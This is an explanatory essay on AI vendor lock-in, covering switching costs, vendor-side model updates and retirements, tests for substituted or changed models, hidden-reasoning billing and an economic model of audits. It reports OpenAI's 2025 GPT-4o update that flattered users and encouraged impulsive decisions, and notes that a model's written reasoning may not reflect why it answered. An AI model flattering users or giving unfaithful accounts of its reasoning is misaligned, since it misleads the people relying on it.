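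Prices alone are not enough to tell whether a customer stays with a closed model because of the cost of moving or because it prefers the model. Suppose a customer pays 50 for a closed model, could get an open-weight one for 10, and would have to spend 30 to move. If the closed model is worth 20 more to the customer, moving would save 40 but give up 20 in value. That gain of 20 is less than the cost of 30, so the cost keeps the customer there. If the closed model is worth 50 more, the customer would stay even if moving were free.

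A modest difference in quality can easily be worth the extra money. If a closed model summarises 90 of every 100 notes correctly and an open-weight one gets 90 per cent as many right, or 81, the number of bad summaries nearly doubles, from 10 to 19. At the 2025 prices, 1,000 notes of 2,000 tokens each would cost $3.72 with the closed model and $0.46 with the open-weight one, so the hospital group would save $3.26 and get 90 more bad summaries. This explains why many customers might ignore a price eight times lower, though not why anyone preferred GPT-4.1 to Qwen.

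OpenRouter is also an odd place to look for lock-in, since it was designed to make switching easy. Developers there can often change models by changing one name in a request, although their prompts and tests may still tie them to the old model. *Proprietary vs Open AI Models* (2026) offers a different explanation, that most companies are still at an early stage of using AI. If so, they may start looking for cheaper models once they know what they need.

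### Customers who moved

A year after Nagle and Yue's data, closed models no longer dominated OpenRouter. Taboga's estimates compare all use of the marketplace with use of the closed models made by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | The four companies' closed models (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
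| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The investor Tunguz found something similar in June 2026, when open-weight models accounted for 69.1 per cent of the tokens that could be classed as open or closed. Many developers on OpenRouter are evidently willing to use cheaper models.

But the table does not show that existing customers left. Use of the four companies' closed models almost tripled between January and July 2026. Total weekly use grew by about 50.5 trillion tokens, and those models accounted for only 17 per cent of the growth. The old work may well have stayed with them while most of the new work went elsewhere, much as Farrell and Shapiro's 1988 model would predict. Tokens are also a poor guide to the number of customers, since one busy coding agent can use more of them than a thousand people asking questions.

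Some customers have left. According to a CNBC report that Taboga cites, the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. So a company can replace its main model completely, at least when the savings are that large. But one example is weak evidence of how often this happens, and journalists are more likely to write about a company that leaves than about one that tried and gave up.

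Klotz offers a reason to expect more such moves. A company that writes its own software with AI depends on an outside model, but several vendors offer comparable models and the company keeps its code. A company that buys a finished application also depends on the vendor for its data formats and its way of working. Klotz concludes that companies are generally less tied to AI infrastructure than to applications. The argument is theoretical and Klotz doesn't test it against data, but it fits Lindy's move.

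The hospital group falls in between. It uses the model through an API, as a software company would, so in principle it could send its requests elsewhere. But the fine-tuned model, the memory and the agent's permissions make the service more like a finished application. If the group had used a standard model with its own prompts and kept its own tests, it would be closer to Lindy's position.

### Using several vendors

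Many companies already buy from more than one AI vendor. Costa cites a January 2026 survey of 100 executives at very large companies, in which 81 per cent used three or more model families, at least in tests. JPMorgan designed its internal AI service, which more than 200,000 employees use, to switch between outside models. Costa argues that companies buy from several vendors because the vendors' models are good at different things, and expects this to last.

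A company with three vendors can still be locked in to each of them if no other vendor could do the same job. The hospital group might use one vendor for triage, another for letters and a third for writing software. It would count as a customer with plenty of choice, yet none of the three could take over another's work next month.

Usage data suggest that most companies do not regularly use a second model. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that more than half of firms used only one model in any given month. Most of the others gave over 90 per cent of their work to a single model, which looks more like trying out alternatives than relying on them. Still, the share of firms that used several models rose from about 25 to 50 per cent in two years.

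Customers often change models, but they frequently stay with the same vendor. None of the ten leading models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed that February. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released a new version of its Sonnet model, customers mostly used it in place of earlier versions of Sonnet. Costa cites a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures in which 66 per cent of teams had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor over the past year, while 11 per cent had changed vendors. That is much higher than the rate among UK cloud customers, fewer than 1 per cent of whom switched provider in a year, although the two figures come from different kinds of evidence.

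Individuals seem to switch between chatbots freely. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed users in late 2025 and found that 82 per cent of 170 active users had used two or more chatbots in the previous six months. They conclude that switching costs are negligible. Most respondents worked or studied in technical fields, and many were recruited through online forums about AI, so the result may not hold for everyone. A person who asks a chatbot for recipes also has far less to rebuild after switching than a hospital does.

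### Executives' forecasts and experience

The software company Zapier surveyed 500 executives at large US companies about their AI vendors and published the results in an April 2026 press release on Business Wire. Of those executives, 89 per cent believed they could switch vendors within four weeks. But of the 66 per cent who had tried to switch, 58 per cent said the move had failed outright or taken significantly more effort than they expected. That is about 190 of the 500 executives. The other 140 or so who had tried presumably found it no harder than they had expected.

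Zapier has an interest in bad news about lock-in because it sells software that connects other companies' products, which its report recommends as a way to stay flexible. Some of the report's headline figures also measure dependence on AI rather than lock-in. According to the report, losing AI services would disrupt key functions at 47 per cent of companies, and another 27 per cent rely on them completely, but a customer can depend on a service without being locked in to one vendor.

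Confidence was much lower in a survey of 1,000 executives in 16 countries by IBM and Oxford Economics, where 71 per cent thought it would be difficult to switch their main AI vendor or model, according to IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk*. Wright's *AI promise meets lock-in reality* (2026) reports that 91 per cent said they did not fully understand what their AI systems depended on. People who don't fully understand these dependencies cannot estimate very accurately how long replacing a system would take, so the answers of those who have tried deserve more weight than forecasts.

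The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) also thinks leaving is becoming harder, and in its 2025 survey it attributed higher switching costs to companies' increasingly complex AI workflows. A year later, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* said switching costs were still rising, which favoured vendors that had signed up large companies early. The firm invests in OpenAI, one of those vendors. It also noted that many OpenAI customers still used older models because they "work well enough". Those customers may face high switching costs, but they may also not want to leave.

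## What an AI vendor can change and what a customer can check

The vendor can change the hospital group's triage model entirely on its own systems, whereas a change to a tractor's software has to reach the machine in the farmer's barn. The vendor can alter the model's weights, the computers that run them, or the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the vendor adds to every request. The group's software would keep sending the same requests to the same address, but it might get different answers.

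### An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o that ran in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

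By Sunday, April 27, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's pre-release checks mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. It had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers.

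Complaints are an unreliable warning that a model has become too agreeable, because users who enjoy being flattered may think the service has improved. ChatGPT's flattery was extreme, and a huge number of people saw it. A triage model that agreed a little too readily with a nurse's first impression might please its users in the same way, and a hospital group has far fewer users to notice the problem. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT.

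### Faults that users noticed first

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. Anthropic found these complaints hard to tell apart from the usual ones and did not start investigating until late August. It eventually found three separate faults, which it described in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

The first fault, introduced on August 5, sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8 per cent of that model's requests until August 29, when a routine change made it more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 per cent. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

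Customers got no warning because Anthropic did not know about the faults either. On September 12, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and put fixes in place. Its tests had missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

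A customer's own tests might not have caught the first fault either. If the hospital group had sent the model 50 test cases a day in mid-August, the chance that at least one reached the wrong servers would have been only about one in three each day, and the model might still have answered that case correctly.

The next spring, deliberate changes to Claude Code caused similar complaints. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company reduced the agent's default reasoning effort on March 4, 2026, to make it faster. On March 26 it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every turn, so the agent kept losing its record of why it was doing things. On April 16 Anthropic added an instruction limiting the model to 25 words between steps. Weeks of testing had found no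 harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 per cent drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it.

Anthropic explained the first of these changes in a message inside the product. Users who disliked the change could choose a higher setting, although most kept the default, and the company reversed it on April 7 after users objected. Anthropic does not mention a similar message for the other two changes, and the people they affected could only report symptoms. None of the three changes affected the API, so a hospital that connected its own software directly to the model would have avoided them.

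### When the vendor retires a model

Farmers can keep using a tractor after Deere stops making it, but when an AI vendor retires a model that runs only on the vendor's own machines, every customer loses it on the same day.

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Paying customers protested, and the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some customers told OpenAI they needed more time to move their work and preferred the older model's warmth. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT for good on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. Business customers could keep it in their own customised versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

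OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by pointing out that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. In a service with 500 million daily users, that would be half a million people. The August protest had kept the model available for six more months, but it gave users no right to continued access.

Customers who use models through an API usually get more notice. The minimum periods come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*:

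| Vendor | Type of model | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Generally available | 6 months |
| OpenAI | Specialised versions, such as those for coding | 3 months |
| OpenAI | Previews | Possibly as little as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | Publicly released | 60 days |

OpenAI can retire a model sooner for safety or legal reasons. It may also sell a customer dedicated computing capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

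Sixty days' notice of a model's retirement may not be enough for a hospital. If the hospital needs two weeks to rewrite its prompts for the replacement, four weeks for doctors to check the results, and four weeks to train staff and get approval, the switch takes 70 days, even if work starts on the day of the announcement. Anthropic announced on June 5, 2026, that it would retire Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, a year after the model's release. A hospital that changed models every year on this schedule would spend ten weeks of each year preparing for the next model.

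A fine-tuned model at OpenAI stops working when OpenAI retires the model it was based on. A customer may also be too far down the supply chain to hear about a retirement directly. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, point out that users of AI products often know little about the companies further up. If a hospital bought its triage system from a software company that rents a model from Anthropic, Anthropic would email the software company, not the hospital.

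Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that this forces some users to switch models and interrupts researchers' comparisons. It has promised to preserve the old models' weights and hopes to make the models available again at some point, but a hospital whose model will be retired in 60 days still has to find a replacement.

### Losing access

Vendors can also withdraw a service from only some customers. In May 2026 OpenAI began closing the service that let customers fine-tune its models themselves. Organisations that had never used it lost access on May 7, and those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on July 2. Remaining customers cannot start new training after January 6, 2027. A hospital that fine-tuned a triage model in 2025 could still run it in February 2027, but could no longer train it on new cases.

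OpenAI also announced in June 2026 that it would close Evals, its platform for testing models, on November 30. It published instructions for moving tests elsewhere, but a customer that kept its only tests with OpenAI had to move them before it could use them to judge a new model.

Sometimes a vendor cuts a single company's access. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, which makes AI programming tools. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said it had less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. That is an understandable commercial reason, but it had nothing to do with Windsurf's customers, who suddenly found it harder to use the model they wanted in the tool they had chosen. A vendor's continuing control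 over its models also became an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

### Why vendors want central control

Because OpenAI controlled which model its users got, it could release a flattering model to all of them, but it could also restore the old one for everybody in about a day. If each customer had run its own copy, OpenAI would have had to persuade each of them to replace it, and some would probably still be running the faulty version. A vendor can also respond to misuse centrally. When people discover a wording that gets a model to help with a crime, the vendor can block it for everyone, unless customers have the right to refuse updates and keep the vulnerable version.

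These arguments justify letting vendors act quickly in an emergency, but not making ordinary changes without notice. Neither OpenAI's sycophantic update nor Anthropic's instruction to Claude Code to write less was an urgent fix. A few days' warning would have caused little trouble, and users would have known what to watch for.

### Testing for a substituted model

A vendor could save money by advertising one model and answering some requests with a cheaper one, such as a smaller model or a quantised version, with weights rounded to take up less memory. The best evidence that this happens concerns unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined three services that claimed to provide access to well-known models and found signs of false claims at some of their endpoints, the addresses where customers send requests.

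Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined several ways to detect substitution. One compares sampled answers from the service with sampled answers from a trusted copy of the advertised model. Suppose the advertised model answers a triage question with "urgent" 80 per cent of the time and "routine" 20 per cent, while a cheaper model says "urgent" only 60 per cent of the time. Two answers from the advertised model will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two from the cheaper model will match with probability 0.52, and one answer from each model will match with probability 0.56. The test adds the first two numbers and subtracts twice the third, which gives 0.08. Identical models would give zero. For longer answers, the test counts the positions at which two texts have the same token.

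Two sets of answers from the same model would also differ by chance, so the auditor pools the two sets, splits them at random many times, and recalculates the gap for each split. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits produce a gap as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

A dishonest vendor can defeat this test by using the cheaper model for only some requests. If it does so for 20 per cent of them, "urgent" appears 76 per cent of the time and the result falls 25-fold, from 0.08 to 0.0032. In Cai and colleagues' experiment with a large model and its quantised version, the test could detect complete substitution but did no better than chance when 20 per cent of the answers were substituted. With smaller models it usually failed even when every answer came from the quantised version.

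Other methods had different weaknesses. In earlier research, a program trained to recognise models by their writing style was about 98 per cent accurate at telling them apart, but Cai and colleagues found that it did no better than chance at telling a model from its quantised version. Testing with well-known questions can also fail, because a vendor can recognise them and send them to the real model.

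Newer tests are better at catching partial substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method in which the auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how unlikely that model would be to produce each answer from the service. An honest provider's settings, such as temperature (which controls how random the answers are), tend to make the whole batch more or less likely, while a substitute model makes a few individual answers stand out as unlikely. The test adjusts for the batch-wide shift and then counts the answers that are still very unlikely.

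When a substitute model answered 10 per cent of 200 requests, this method detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent at each of 26 ordinary endpoints. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, it never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests. That is a serious gap, since an older version is an obvious substitute. The auditor also needs the advertised model's weights, so outsiders cannot use the method on closed models.

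*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a reseller's answers with those of the official service, which doesn't require access to the model's weights. When asked to pick a random number, letter or colour, models give some answers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. Each audit repeated five such questions for a total of 250 requests, at an estimated cost of less than 5 cents. The test was good at detecting resellers that had replaced the model completely. It also raised alarms when the model was the same but some settings had changed, and it cannot distinguish between the two cases.

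This works for resellers because they can be compared with the official service. A hospital that buys a closed model directly from its maker has no independent copy to compare it with. Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware, a sealed part of a processor that can certify which program and weights it is running. In their test, it reduced a busy server's output by less than 3 per cent. But the vendor has to install it, and the customer needs a trustworthy record of the correct weights.

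### Has the model changed since last month?

Even without an independent copy, the group could rerun its 1,000 test cases every week and compare the service's answers with its earlier ones. If the number of correct rankings drops sharply, something has probably changed, though the group won't know what.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper way to detect changes. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. If the probability of "urgent" falls from 71 to 68 per cent, the model will usually give the same answer, but the returned logarithm will be different. The test sends a single letter, "x", and requests one token in reply. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking an endpoint every hour would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the sampling test that Cai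 and colleagues studied.

Researchers monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, so publishing the weights does not guarantee that a provider keeps running the same version in the same way. The researchers detected no changes at the 19 OpenAI endpoints they monitored. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Nobody outside those companies therefore knows whether they had altered a model or only replaced hardware or software.

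The method also depends on probabilities that providers can withhold. Only 23 per cent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only the model's answers. This method looks for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers, because even a tiny change to the model can then alter how often it gives each one. The method is most sensitive at low temperature, so it may be less effective on Claude now that Anthropic has removed customers' control over temperature from the newest version of its API, a change made in October 2026.

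### Reasoning that customers pay for but cannot read

Customers pay for a model's intermediate reasoning even when the vendor shows them only a summary. OpenAI bills hidden reasoning tokens as output, according to its documentation as cited in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025). The paper gives an example of a request that used 2,624 of these tokens. If the visible answer was 100 tokens long, the customer could read less than 4 per cent of the output it paid for.

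Researchers have tried to design audits that check the bill without revealing the reasoning. *CoIn* (2025) proposes a scheme in which the vendor supplies digital fingerprints of the hidden text and an auditor checks a sample. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three such audits, including this one, and found that a dishonest vendor could pass all of them. In the worst case, an honest bill of $100 could become about $1,569. Even when customers could read the full reasoning, a vendor could overstate the number of tokens by about 51 per cent, because the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. These findings do not show that any vendor has overcharged.

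The underlying weakness is that the auditor relies on evidence from the company it is auditing. Agents are even harder to audit because, as *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns, a vendor could also add unnecessary model calls. The hospital group has no easy way to know whether its agent needed 12 calls or 20 to book a scan.

Hidden reasoning also makes behaviour hard to check. Suppose the triage model moves a patient down the list and the summary of its reasoning mentions a normal heart rate. The hospital would want to know if the full reasoning also referred to the patient's history of missed appointments, but the summary may leave that out. Even the full reasoning would not prove why the model moved the patient, since a model can write down reasons that did not determine its answer.

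Vendors have reasons to hide this reasoning besides preventing copying. Hoque and colleagues note that it could help people get around safety measures and may contain private information. These are good reasons not to publish the reasoning, but weaker reasons to withhold it from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

### What queries alone cannot reveal

Customers can find common faults by testing a model from outside, but they can easily miss rare ones. If a model mistranslates one dosage in 5,000, a run of 1,000 random tests has an 82 per cent chance of missing the fault. A clinic would need about 15,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and somebody would have to check every translation. Random tests are even less likely to find a fault that appears only after an unusual phrase.

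*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits require more than querying a model and reading its outputs. An auditor with the weights can trace how a model's output depends on each part of its input and use this to search for inputs that make it fail, instead of guessing. The auditor can also study the model's internal workings and fine-tune it to see whether harmful abilities remain. Training data and records of the vendor's own tests help an auditor decide where to look. The paper suggests protecting trade secrets with technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as letting auditors work on the vendor's premises.

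Applied to the hospital group, the difference looks roughly like this:

| What an auditor wants to know | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| How well the model ranks typical patients | Queries and cases with agreed answers |
| Whether its behaviour has changed | Queries and saved earlier results |
| Whether a reseller provides the advertised model | Queries and a trusted copy or official service |
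| Whether rare inputs make it fail | Queries can find some; weights make the search more effective |
| Whether the model saw the test cases during training | Training data |
| Which patients' requests a fault affected | The vendor's logs |

The hospital can record its own requests and the answers it receives, but not which server or version of the model produced each answer. In August 2025, only Anthropic could work out which requests had gone to the wrong servers. Access to the model's weights would not have helped with that fault, which lay in how the company directed requests. The research on billing suggests that even logs are useful only if the auditor can trust them.

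Researchers who test models from outside also risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. During the 2024 review of exemptions from Section 1201, the copyright provision that restricts bypassing software locks, they asked for permission to bypass protections on generative AI systems to study bias and other harmful output. The Librarian of Congress refused that October. The Register of Copyrights, who advises the Librarian, had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. A farmer with a copyright exemption can work on the tractor she has, but a vendor can close a researcher's account even if copyright law allows the research.

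## Whether customers who cannot leave stop checking

A customer can do many checks without the vendor's permission, but they cost money. Suppose the hospital group suspects that its triage model has got worse, and would have to pay senior doctors $30,000 to review enough cases to prove it. If the group could easily leave, proof might win it a refund or a repair worth $100,000, so the review would be worth paying for. If the vendor knows that the group cannot leave, it may offer only $10,000, and the group would lose money by checking.

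In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) build a mathematical model on this reasoning to explain why a vendor might produce all the safety documents buyers ask for and still do too little to make its system safe.

### How the model works

The vendor moves first, choosing the system's auditability and how much mitigation to do. Auditability is how far the vendor opens the system to checks, for example by providing logs and allowing tests. Mitigation is work that makes harm less likely, such as retraining the model after an error. The customer sees both choices and buys the system if its auditability reaches a minimum set by procurement rules. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system, which by now is expensive to replace. Harm may follow, and a regulator penalises the vendor only if there is evidence.

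| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| *t* | Auditability | 0.2, the minimum for a sale |
| *e* | Mitigation | The vendor chooses |
| *m* | Monitoring | The customer chooses |
| *s* | Switching cost | 9 or 1 |
| θ | Chance of harm with no mitigation | 0.6 |
| κ | The customer's loss if harm occurs | 1 |
| δ | Share of that loss the customer could recover, given evidence and free switching | 1 |
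| α, β | How strongly auditability and monitoring add to the evidence | 1 each |
| λ*F* | Penalty on the vendor when there is evidence | 1 |
| Δ | Extra exposure to penalties from an independent audit | 0 or 1 |
| *k*<sub>m</sub>, *k*<sub>e</sub> | How steeply the costs of monitoring and mitigation rise | 1 each |

The chance of harm is θ − *e*, so mitigation of 0.2 would reduce a 60 per cent chance of harm to 40 per cent. The chance of obtaining evidence is *p* = 1 − exp(−α*t* − β*m*), where exp(*x*) is the constant 2.718… raised to the power *x*. More auditability or monitoring raises *p*, but each addition helps less than the one before.

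Evidence helps the customer by giving it recourse, such as compensation or a believable threat to leave. Burnat and Davidson model the share of its loss that the customer can recover as δ/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the switching cost. If switching is free, the customer recovers δ. A switching cost of 1 halves that share, and a cost of 9 leaves a tenth of it.

The customer increases its monitoring until a little more would cost as much as it could expect to recover:

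*k*<sub>m</sub>*m* = κ(θ − *e*) × δ/(1 + *s*) × β exp(−α*t* − β*m*)

The left side is the cost of slightly more monitoring. On the right side, κ(θ − *e*) is the loss the customer expects from harm, δ/(1 + *s*) is the share of that loss it could recover, and the last term is the extra chance of obtaining evidence. When *s* rises, the right side shrinks, so the customer monitors less.

The vendor provides the minimum auditability and no more, since anything beyond it costs money and helps others build a case against the vendor. It chooses its mitigation according to

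*e* = (λ*F*/*k*<sub>e</sub>) × (*H* + Δ), where *H* = 1 − exp(−α*t* − β*m*)/(1 + β*m*),

up to a maximum of θ, at which point no harm remains. *H* is the pressure on the vendor from evidence that its own disclosures and the customer's monitoring produce. It is slightly larger than *p* because mitigation brings the vendor a second benefit. A customer with a safer system monitors it less, and so finds less evidence of whatever harm is left.

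### The worked example

With the values in the table above, the two conditions give these results:

| | High lock-in, no audit | Low lock-in, no audit | Low lock-in, strong audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching cost (*s*) | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent audit (Δ) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of loss recoverable | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Monitoring (*m*) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Chance of evidence (*p*) | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
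| Mitigation (*e*) | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Expected harm | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0 |

If the switching cost rises from 1 to 9, the customer can recover only 10 per cent of its loss instead of 50 per cent, so it cuts its monitoring by more than two-thirds. With less monitoring, evidence is less likely to emerge, so the vendor has less to fear from penalties and mitigates less. The chance of harm rises from 27 to 37 per cent.

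Auditability stays at 0.2 throughout, so someone who read only the vendor's documents would see no difference between the safer system and the more dangerous one. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance, meaning the vendor meets the visible requirement but does less mitigation than would be best for society. In the example the best level is 0.6, because each further reduction in harm is worth more than it costs until no harm remains.

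Going from high to low lock-in cuts expected harm by about 27 per cent. Even with free switching (*s* = 0) and no audit, the same equations give a 21 per cent chance of harm, because the customer has to pay for its own monitoring and has less reason to monitor as the system gets safer.

An independent audit puts direct pressure on the vendor, so its effect does not depend on the customer's recourse. To eliminate harm in the example, *H* and Δ must add up to 0.6. Once no harm remains, the customer has nothing to monitor, and *H* is 0.18 whatever the switching cost. An audit of about 0.42 is therefore enough whether or not the customer can leave. With *s* = 9 and a weaker audit of 0.2, the chance of harm is 19 per cent, which is still lower than with free switching and no audit.

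These comparisons make audits look somewhat better than they are, because the model leaves out their cost. The strong audit in the last column is also equivalent to catching the vendor every time harm occurs. Burnat and Davidson warn that an audit can become a ritual that suits both the auditor and the company. Such an audit would add almost nothing to Δ.

They also consider mandatory incident reports and liability for the harm itself. Both increase mitigation the same way an audit does, by adding to the vendor's expected penalties without relying on the customer.

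### What the model assumes

Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism rather than estimating them from data, so the 27 per cent is not a forecast for any real policy. Their model also has one vendor and one period. A real vendor that hopes to sell to other hospitals next year has a reason to fix a fault even when the hospital that found it cannot leave.

The formula δ/(1 + *s*) builds in the link between lock-in and weak recourse, and it shrinks every kind of recourse equally. That is reasonable for a threat to leave, but not for a court award, which a customer can win even if it cannot change vendors. Suppose half of the customer's recourse came from the courts and did not depend on switching costs. At *s* = 9, the customer could then recover 55 per cent of its loss instead of 10 per cent, and the chance of harm would be 26 per cent instead of 37. Reducing the switching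 cost from 9 to 1 would then cut harm by only about 10 per cent. Much of the model's result therefore depends on how much a customer's legal rights are worth when it cannot leave.

The model also assumes that the customer can see how safe the system is before monitoring begins, so monitoring serves only to collect proof against the vendor. A real hospital monitors a system partly to find out whether anything is wrong, and it can often protect its patients without the vendor's help. If the doctors' review found that the system underrated chest pain, the group could tell its nurses to reassess those patients. If that prevented $50,000 of harm, the $30,000 review would be worth doing even if the vendor offered nothing.

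A customer who expects to be stuck for years may gain more from such knowledge than one about to leave, because it will use the system for longer. Even in the model, a customer with a switching cost of 9 would monitor as closely as one with a switching cost of 1 if the customer with the higher switching cost had five times as much to lose.

### When being stuck makes customers louder

Albert Hirschman, who coined the terms "exit" and "voice", worried that customers could leave too easily. He concluded that Nigeria's railways performed so badly despite competition from trucks because "the most aroused and potentially most vocal customers" had switched to trucks, as quoted in The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*. He similarly argued that when a state school declines, the parents who care most about quality are the first to pay for a private one.

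The same thing could happen with AI. Imagine that 100 hospital groups use one triage model and only five have the staff to test it properly. If leaving is easy, those five may go elsewhere at the first serious fault, and the other 95 will hear nothing about it. If the five have to stay, they have a strong reason to demand a repair, which would help all 100. Burnat and Davidson's model cannot capture this because it has only one customer.

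*Testing Hirschman’s exit, voice, and loyalty model* (2021) explains that Hirschman's book supports two predictions about customers with no alternative. These customers may complain the most because they can do nothing else, or they may keep quiet because a provider can ignore customers who cannot leave. Under the second prediction, people complain most when they have one alternative, which gives their complaints some force, and complain less as they gain more options.

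The paper tested both predictions on patients in Britain. Participants imagined that their family doctor's service had got worse, and learned that they could choose no other practice, one other or four others. The number of alternatives did not affect whether they would complain. When the practice acknowledged the problem and promised to improve, participants were more satisfied and less inclined to leave. Participants only imagined the decline, so the experiment may understate how strongly trapped patients would react to a real one.

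Real airline passengers behaved more as Hirschman expected. Gans and colleagues studied tweets about airlines and found that a drop in quality increased complaints more when the airline operated a large share of the flights in a market, which left passengers with fewer alternatives. Miller (2016), commenting on an early version of the study, asked whether these complaints make the airline improve its service.

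Deere's customers are the best evidence that captive customers can achieve something. They could not easily give up machines worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, so many of them campaigned and sued, and they now have a repair tool they lacked before. But a farmer knows at once when a combine has stopped and doesn't need an expensive review to prove it. Farmers could also turn to others for help, including state legislators, the FTC and the courts.

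Lock-in should make customers complain more when faults are obvious and someone other than the vendor can act on a complaint. It should make them check less when a fault takes deliberate effort to find and only the vendor can fix it. A slight drop in a triage model's accuracy is much closer to the second case. Fear of retaliation, which European trade groups reported among VMware's customers, would also discourage complaints. The most effective critics may be customers who could leave with some difficulty, since they have a reason to complain first and can threaten to leave.

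### Evidence from other industries

Shareholders provide one test of whether people who cannot leave stop checking. An index fund buys the shares in a published list, such as the 500 largest American companies, and generally has to keep them while they stay on the list. An active fund can sell a company that it thinks is badly run. *Do Index Funds Monitor?* (Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues, 2022) found that index funds were less likely than active funds to vote against managers on contentious governance questions. It found no evidence that index funds made up for this by pressing companies publicly or privately.

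That fits Burnat and Davidson's prediction, but lock-in may not be the reason. An earlier version of the study found that index funds do drop 16 per cent of their holdings each year, though not to punish bad management. Heath and colleagues' *Passive Investors are Passive Monitors* (2019) also points out that index fund managers gain little from improving one company, because they aim to match the index. A hospital's position is different because it gains a great deal from a better triage model.

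Local governments are closer to the hospital's position, because they buy services they need from contractors they may struggle to replace. In *A Closer Look at Contract Accountability*, Girth (2014) surveyed and interviewed local government managers across the United States about contractors who performed badly. Managers could impose sanctions but often did not, partly because the process was burdensome and partly because they depended on the contractor. This directly supports the link that Burnat and Davidson assume between lock-in and weak recourse. It is weaker evidence about monitoring, since these managers already knew the work was poor.

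Hospitals' behaviour does not fit the simple claim that dependent customers stop checking. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed a survey of American hospitals about models that predict outcomes such as which patients will deteriorate. In 2024, 80 per cent of the hospitals using these models got at least some of them from the supplier of their electronic records system, which is expensive to replace. Yet 82 per cent of users had evaluated at least some models for accuracy, and 79 per cent had evaluated or monitored some after installing them, though only 58 per cent did so for all or most of their models.

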